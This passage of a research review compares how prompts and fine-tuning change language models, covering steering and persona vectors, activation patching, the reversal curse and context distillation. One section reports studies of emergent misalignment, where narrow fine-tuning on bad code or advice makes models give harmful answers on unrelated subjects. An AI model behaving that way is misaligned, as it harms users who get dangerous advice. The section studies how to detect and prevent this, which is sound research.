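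where $\mu$ is the average of $z$ over many inputs. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of the adapter's improvement over the base model. Removing the constant part still left 61%, so on these tasks either part could do most of the work, and the constant part was sufficient but not necessary.

They also report that the change in a model's hidden states had an average cosine of 0.91 with its own mean across inputs. An adapter with random weights scored almost as high, at 0.84, because hidden states in a language model have a large common component, which almost any matrix turns into a large common output. A better comparison is between the adapter's constant part and a separately trained constant vector. Their cosine averaged 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a random adapter.

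With the separately trained vectors, one per layer and added at every position, the models answered 74.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA, 71.8% for full fine-tuning and 62.0% with no adaptation. Since the added vectors are the same for every question, the frozen model must compute everything that distinguishes one answer from another. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the required ability and that adaptation only has to activate it. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors similarly came close to full fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning for most models and datasets.

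### Traits extracted with prompts

If prompting and fine-tuning can each act through one vector, the two vectors might be the same. The best evidence that they sometimes point in similar directions comes from persona vectors, a kind of steering vector introduced in 2025 by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computes a persona vector by averaging a model's activations over responses given under an instruction to show a trait, then subtracting the average for responses given under the opposite instruction. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original study showed that these prompt-derived vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

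Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers about unrelated subjects. *Where is the Mind?* argues that fine-tuning is equivalent to steering if it adds a multiple of a persona vector. This is true, but a correlation between the vector and the model's behaviour does not establish that fine-tuning adds such a multiple.

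Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the causal claim on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described them as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Repeating this in four subject areas gave a small set of directions, called a subspace. Nadaf fixed this subspace before training any misaligned model with it.

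| Intervention | Prompt-derived subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed only when the fine-tuned model answers | 36% of the misalignment disappears | Almost no change |
| Added to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers | No misalignment |

Directions found with prompts affect both what fine-tuning produces and how the unmodified model behaves, which is much stronger evidence of overlap between prompting and fine-tuning than similar activations. However, removing these directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may depend on other mechanisms, or removal may be less effective after training. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning to give the narrow bad advice, so the intervention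 may not specifically prevent that behavior from spreading to other subjects. The result comes from one model, and a complete test would also remove the directions from a model that a prompt has made reckless.

Nadaf also compared three published models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Their activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, versus 0.11 for random adapters. This fits the idea that fine-tuning uses an existing direction. In line with that, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona directions form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model.

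Fine-tuning does not always act in this way, even when the model's behaviour seems similar. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examines whether a model's internal representation of a false statement moves towards its representation of true ones. In Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuning the model to play a historical persona moved the representations of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model adopted the persona's identity almost every time. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment moved the representations of a different set of falsehoods by 0.28. Whether fine-tuning resembles prompting may depend on what the model learns from the fine-tuning data.

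### Different routes to a similar final state

Gröger and colleagues directly compared examples in a prompt, a LoRA adapter and trained constant vectors. They tested four traits, such as answering in French; three transformations, such as returning the last word of the input; and two arbitrary mappings, a letter cipher and a table of words. The prompt contained four examples, plus the whole table for the arbitrary mappings. The first three rows give the improvement over the base model on a scale from 0 to 1.

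| | Examples in the prompt | LoRA | Constant vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on traits | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Improvement on transformations | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Improvement on arbitrary mappings | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Share kept by the constant part, traits | 64% | 87% | – |
| Share kept by the constant part, transformations | 46% | 89% | – |

For the examples, the constant part is the average change that they make to the hidden states. It keeps less of the improvement than LoRA's constant part does, so the effect of the examples depends more on the query. (The trait scores understate what the examples achieved. For two of the traits, including talking like a pirate, the score measured overlap with sentences that the trained models had learned to imitate, and prompted models often sounded like pirates in words of their own.)

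The constant vectors from training were almost at right angles to those from the examples at every layer. Gröger and colleagues take this as a sign that training and examples work in different ways, but the two sets of vectors aren't quite comparable. Those from training are what the method adds at one layer, while those from the examples are the total change built up by that layer. Comparing total changes on both sides is fairer. On four standard tasks, the cosine between the total changes from LoRA and from the examples was about zero in the first tenth of the layers and 0.74 in the last tenth.

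A prompt and an adapter can change a model's early state in different ways but still have similar effects on its later state. Suppose a prompt adds $(1, 0, 0)$ to an early state and an adapter adds $(0, 1, 0)$. A later MLP responds to either change by adding $(0, 0, 3)$, which makes the model answer in French. The total changes are then $(1, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 1, 3)$, and their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.9.

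Deleting the first coordinate before the MLP would remove only the prompt's effect, and deleting the third coordinate after it would remove both effects. An ablation near the output can therefore show that two interventions share a final stage without showing that they share anything before it. Some convergence is inevitable when both models give the same answer. The last layer's vector determines the next token's probabilities, so two changes that make "oui" more probable will usually share a component.

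The reverse inference is also unsafe, because vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found vectors with cosines of at most 0.04 that changed behaviour to a comparable degree. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same hidden function with different random seeds and also found low cosine similarity. The trained vectors also differed from the difference between the activations for the function's real name and its code name, although that vector worked in early layers too. Both kinds of vector may feed into the same later computation, which comparing their directions can't reveal.

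### Patching and ablation

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another and tests whether a behaviour transfers with it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a high standard for identifying a circuit, a group of components that together produce a behaviour. Patching the circuit should restore the behaviour, ablating it should remove the behaviour, replacing it with something simpler should preserve the behaviour, and the results should hold for new examples.

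*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses patching to follow a prompt's effect through several stages. The model has to continue patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. With one example, it was right 17% of the time. Copying in the activations of selected attention heads from a run with ten examples raised its accuracy to 88%. Copying only the activations of the last-stage heads, which retrieve the answer, raised it to 67%. So the earlier heads also matter, and a vector taken near the output would miss part of how the examples work.

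In a small transformer trained from scratch, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) separates learning from the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights. The intact model was 77% accurate on a test of learning from the prompt and 22% accurate on a test of stored knowledge. With only three selected directions in its weights left intact, it scored 75% on the prompt test and 10% on the stored-knowledge test. With only a fourth direction left intact, it scored 1% on the prompt test and 99% on the stored-knowledge test. This is the clearest separation in any of these experiments, but the stored knowledge came from the model's original training. Fine-tuning a pretrained model may make more use of the circuits that prompts use.

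There is some evidence that instruction tuning reuses much of a model's existing machinery. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning. The connections between components overlapped less, and the amount of overlap depended on how many connections were counted. For Qwen, it was 0.67 among the ten most important connections and 0.35 among the top thousand. Because the paper compares two sets of weights, it doesn't show that a prompt could have had the same effect through the same heads.

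None of these three studies disables the same components in both a prompted model and a model fine-tuned for the same task. Nadaf's experiment comes closest, but it uses a set of directions instead of heads or MLPs.

### Why a vector may carry a task but not a document

Like an averaged steering vector, a trained constant vector works best when every input needs a similar change, such as a push towards French. A document about two invented towns, one in the north and one in the south, requires more, because the vector has to store each town's location and the frozen layers have to be able to use a town's name to pick out the right one.

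The word table in the experiments by Gröger and colleagues is a small version of this problem, with 26 arbitrary entries. LoRA's constant part kept 64% of the improvement on the table, the lowest share for any task or behaviour, compared with 92% for the transformations. Still, constant vectors trained directly on the arbitrary mappings learned much of them, so they can hold some new facts. One vector per layer provides tens of thousands of numbers to store them in. But a document has many more facts than the table has entries, and people can ask about them in many ways.

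*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Such a combination could preserve what the examples have in common, such as the relation between a word and its opposite, but unrelated facts have little in common to preserve.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the error left by an adapter that can change a model only along $k$ randomly chosen directions. In a simple regression problem where the task is a random vector with $d$ entries, at least a fraction $1 - k/d$ of the original error remains. With 1,000 entries and 8 directions, that is 99.2%. A LoRA adapter trained on a document can leave less error, because training adapts its directions to the content. The bound is more relevant to methods that fix the directions before processing the text.

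### Generated adapters and the prompts they replace

No published study seems to compare a model's activations when it uses a hypernetwork-generated adapter with the same model's activations when the document is in its prompt. Yang and colleagues compared generated adapters with fine-tuned ones and found that the generated adapters concentrate their changes in fewer directions. This finding describes the kind of adapter a hypernetwork generates, but doesn't show whether the adapter has the same effect on the model as the document.

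Static patches are a partial exception. Mazzawi and colleagues fit theirs to the prompted model's attention outputs, so the activations should be similar on the fitting examples. Measurements on new questions would be more informative. An experimenter could compare the change that the document makes at each layer with the change that the patch or adapter makes. Copying the last token's activations from each run into the plain model, one layer at a time, would then show at which layers each intervention has changed them enough to produce the answer.

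## Experiments that compare how prompts and weight updates generalise

In tests with invented facts, models often draw different conclusions from a fact in the prompt than from the same fact learned through fine-tuning, which would be unexpected if the two methods shared a mechanism. A model with a fact in its prompt can usually answer a question that reverses the fact, but a model fine-tuned on the same sentence usually can't. Adding the missing conclusions to the training data closes much of this gap, so the failure depends at least partly on which weight update training finds, not only on the limits of what a weight update can do.

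### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned language models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and that Berglund's team paired them at random so that no model could know the answers in advance. When the fine-tuned model received only the description, it assigned the right name no higher a probability than it assigned random words.

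*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the order of the names. If X is Y's son, then Y is X's parent, not X's son.

More varied training text doesn't solve the problem by itself. According to *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), earlier studies found that paraphrasing the training sentences doesn't help, but reversing all or part of them does.

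### The same facts in a prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared prompting with fine-tuning, mainly on Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on the training set for 200 to 1,000 steps or put the whole set in the prompt, except that for the largest datasets the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents. They then checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

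On the celebrity dataset, the prompted model got nearly all the reversals right and the fine-tuned model almost none. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, which would be right about one time in four. It always chose names it had learned to predict at the end of a training sentence, and the correct names had only ever come first. Its score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to learn the reversed facts.

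Lampinen and colleagues used nonsense words in their own datasets to rule out prior knowledge. One dataset has a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated with ten different openings. The model has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and the opposite. Prompting did better here too, but by a smaller margin. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the prompted model's score considerably, so unfamiliar words seem to make prompting less effective.

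To test deduction, Lampinen and colleagues used 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model had to pick the valid conclusion, here "All troff are yomp", from six statements. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better. They suggest that the fine-tuned model relied partly on word associations, which give the right answer for only some kinds of syllogism.

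Their largest dataset consists of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with all nouns, verbs and adjectives disguised. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on this dataset, probably because the model could infer them from related facts. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer that eagles are birds from a separate statement that eagles have wings. Prompting was still better on reversals and syllogisms, but it had hardly any advantage for categories about which the articles stated only one fact.

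Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They gave a model the training documents in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals and better than prompting on many of the category tests. The added text stated conclusions that the original text only implied, without adding new information about the invented world.

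### Controls for data, format and training length

The added text also gives the model more to train on, which might explain the improvement. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the amount of training text separately, using small transformers trained from scratch. Their training data contained 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The models learned the facts and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right from memory. They did very well when the researchers put the relevant training document in the prompt. Larger training batches gave no such improvement, and adding irrelevant documents to the prompt helped little.

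Models also have to learn to reverse a fact in the prompt. When the researchers left out the training documents that showed a fact together with its reversal, accuracy with the retrieved document fell to about 12%. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) likewise reports a reversal curse within the prompt for small models trained on little text.

The format of the training data can matter as much as its content. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) uses 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. Two smaller models did poorly even with the news in the prompt.

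In the best remedy Park and colleagues tested, the model wrote questions about a news item, answered them with the item in its prompt, and then trained on the questions and answers alone. For the larger models, this worked nearly as well as prompting in mathematics and coding. But the models learned almost nothing from the same questions and answers when each training conversation began with the news item. Park and colleagues attribute this to the item already making the answers easy to predict, which leaves little error to learn from.

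The number of gradient steps matters too, because a model can memorise a fact long before it can use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models biomedical facts, such as which gene an embryo expresses and which drug targets that gene, then asked which drug targets the gene that the embryo expresses. Six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled at least 98.6% of the individual facts but answered only 8% to 18% of these two-step questions. With further training, the models learned to answer some of the remaining questions well after they had memorised the facts. They never learned to answer others, because the training loss was already close to zero and the weights had almost stopped changing. Testing too early makes fine-tuning look worse than it is, but extra steps alone don't fix all of these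 failures.

Fine-tuning on facts can also damage a model's general abilities, which could be mistaken for a failure of deduction. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) reports an average drop of 28.1 points on five general benchmarks. Keeping the model close to its original answers to general instructions reduced the drop to 2.4 points, and the model learned the new facts just as well. Comparisons without such a safeguard may overstate how badly fine-tuned models reason with new facts.

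### Reversal in later models

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) found the reversal gap again in a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They mixed the model's original instruction and reasoning data into the fine-tuning to prevent forgetting. They also trained the model to output the celebrities' names at random, so that every name had been an answer and the earlier bias was less likely to distort the result. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication.

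They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach the fine-tuned model to reason at length before answering. The model did about as well on syllogisms as a model with all the facts in its prompt. It did better than chance on reversals with no other route to the answer, but much worse than the prompted model. It could propose a name and check it by recalling the fact in the original direction, but these checks were unreliable.

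Chaudhry and colleagues also found a limit to the earlier success with added conclusions. The added text improved strict reversals on the dataset it described, probably because it contained the test questions, but not on a second dataset without such additions. Training on some reversals therefore doesn't teach a model to reverse everything else it has memorised, which fits the failure on the 200 missing reversals in *Latent learning*.

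Changing the training objective can help more. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), this raised Llama's accuracy at naming people from their descriptions from 0% to about 70%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined objectives that make a model fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. These worked only if training made the model predict the name that came first in the sentence as well as the one that came second. Internal measurements suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact they could read either way.

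The reversal curse was still a practical concern in October 2026, when *Distilling Directional Verification* proposed a way to keep one model's wrong reverse answers out of another model's training data.

### Where fine-tuning does better

Prompting doesn't generalise better in every case. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 models artificial languages generated by formal grammars. They gave the models the same example strings either in the prompt or as training data, and chose the best number of training passes or repetitions for each method. They then tested whether each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one small error, scoring the results from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

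With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also did better in most models with the same number of examples, although prompting came close in three models with about 7 billion parameters. On grammars with some rules changed, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only for the smallest change.

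This is consistent with the results on reversals, because new strings from the same grammar resemble the training data, whereas a reversed question requires the model to use a fact in a way it wasn't trained to. Prompting also needs a capable model. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse on syllogisms with the dataset in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

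*When Thoughts Become Memory* offers one interpretation of such cases. Under its assumptions, if all the examples fit in the context and the model retains them, any advantage of fine-tuning over prompting is a lower bound on how much performance the prompted model loses by failing to use that information.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared how hard each test string was to predict after prompting and after fine-tuning. The two sets of difficulty scores correlated positively, but the correlation stayed below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples increased. Prompting and fine-tuning thus became less alike as both improved at the task, which is some evidence against a shared mechanism.

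### The update that training finds and the updates that exist

Prompts and weight updates may differ on reversals because they work by different mechanisms. Or there may be a weight update that would generalise as the prompt does, but gradient descent on the text finds a different one.

The second explanation is easy to illustrate with a single linear layer. Let $v_1$ be the vector that reaches the layer for a question in the trained direction and $v_2$ the vector for the reversed question. Suppose that the prompt changes the layer's outputs by $t_1$ and $t_2$. An update that imitates the prompt on both questions has to satisfy

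$$\Delta W\,v_1 = t_1,\qquad \Delta W\,v_2 = t_2.$$

Now train the layer on the first question only, starting from $\Delta W = 0$ and minimising the squared error. Every gradient step adds a column vector times $v_1^T$, so with a small enough learning rate the update converges to

$$\Delta W = \frac{t_1\,v_1^T}{|v_1|^2}.$$

This is the token patch for the first question. With $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$, $t_1 = (3, 1)$ and $t_2 = (1, 2)$, the update that training finds and one that imitates the prompt are

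$$\text{found: }\begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{imitates the prompt: }\begin{pmatrix}3 & 1\\1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices are exact for the first question, so they have the same training loss. On the reversed question, the first matrix changes nothing and the second gives the right result. In a real network, the vectors for the two questions overlap and many layers interact, so fine-tuning on the first question may transfer to the reversed one to some extent. But the example shows that training can fail to find an update that the architecture allows.

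Fine-tuning on added conclusions scored about the same as the prompt on the celebrity reversals, so real models can have weights that give those answers. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also greatly improved performance on reversals by training on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed text.

The result of training also depends on the model's starting weights. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that after identical training on the same new facts, models can differ in which kinds of request retrieve those facts, depending on which forms of request they trained on earlier.

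Dai, Rao and colleagues got fine-tuned models to answer more two-step questions correctly by copying the models' vectors at the name in the question from one layer into another. This raised accuracy from 8–18% to 32–54%. These scores are upper limits, because the researchers chose the most effective layers by checking the answers. The copying added no new facts, so fine-tuning had often stored the information in a layer where the later computation didn't use it. Training the models to make a middle layer's representation more like a later layer's nearly doubled two-step accuracy on Qwen 2.5.

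The reversal curse is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on a text doesn't produce the update equivalent to having that text in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about whether some other update could work by the same mechanism as the prompt. Even if a fine-tuned model and a prompted model scored equally, they could be using different mechanisms. If Coda-Forno and colleagues are right, a model trained on a fact in both directions has learned two entries, whereas a prompted model needs only one copy of the sentence, because the tokens of a later question can attend to both names in it.

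### Adapters trained to match the prompted model

Context distillation trains the adapter to match the prompted model's answers. The prompted model can answer a reversed question, so including that question in training pushes the adapter towards the same answer. Fine-tuning on the passage alone provides no such signal. Park and colleagues describe their questions and answers as a simplified form of context distillation, and their method's success suggests that much of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning comes from the training signal.

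Distillation constrains the adapter only on the text used in training. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) widens this coverage by having the unprompted model write its own answers and training it towards the prompted model's probabilities at each token. However, *When Context Returns* (2026) found that models distilled in this way often got worse when the original context was put back, even on questions they had answered correctly without it. Repeating an instruction in a prompt would probably do much less harm. A penalty that kept the answers stable with and without the context reduced the problem in 12 of 14 configurations.

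An adapter from a hypernetwork would be a stronger test than one distilled on a single passage, because it isn't trained on questions about the new passage. If it answered reversed questions as well as the prompted model, the hypernetwork would have learned a general way to write facts into weights so that they can be recalled in both directions. This is plausible for the hypernetwork that Charakorn and colleagues trained to match a prompted model, since the answers to questions about ordinary web pages are probably sometimes at the start of a sentence and sometimes at the end.

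No one seems to have published a reversal test of such adapters or of static patches. The closest thing to a paraphrase test of static patches is the experiment in which dictionary patches failed on new question templates. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) tested deduction in *PropMEND*, where they trained a hypernetwork to modify the gradient from a new fact before applying it to the model. This almost doubled accuracy on multi-step questions whose answers the fact didn't state, but the advantage was considerably smaller for unfamiliar entities and relations.

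Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, tested adapters generated by a hypernetwork on rephrased questions and on questions requiring up to four steps. On subjects outside the training set, the hypernetwork's performance improved faster with base model size than that of LoRA or full fine-tuning, though faster improvement doesn't by itself mean a higher score. The hypernetwork received only one of the facts needed for each multi-step question, so the test doesn't show whether an adapter can combine several new facts. The questions also always followed the facts in their original direction.

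A direct experiment could use a few hundred invented passages, such as "Maud Telling designed the lighthouse at Orrin Point. She was born in Vask." Researchers would ask the model what Telling designed, rephrase the question, and then ask who designed the lighthouse (a reversal) and where its designer was born (a deduction). They would compare putting the passage in the prompt with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation, a static patch and a generated adapter. For a fair comparison, the fine-tuned, distilled and generated adapters should change the same matrices at the same rank, and all methods should have similar accuracy on the direct questions. Every name should also appear equally often as an answer in training, so that differences in familiarity don't affect the results.

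The most informative experiment would be to train the hypernetwork twice, once with reversed questions and once without. If adapters from the version trained without them still answered reversed questions as the prompted model does, matching the prompt on some kinds of question would be enough to find an update that generalises like it. If only the version trained with them succeeded, distillation would, like fine-tuning, transfer mainly to the kinds of question used in training. If both versions failed but distillation directly on the reversed questions succeeded, a suitable update would exist but the hypernetwork would not have learned to produce it.
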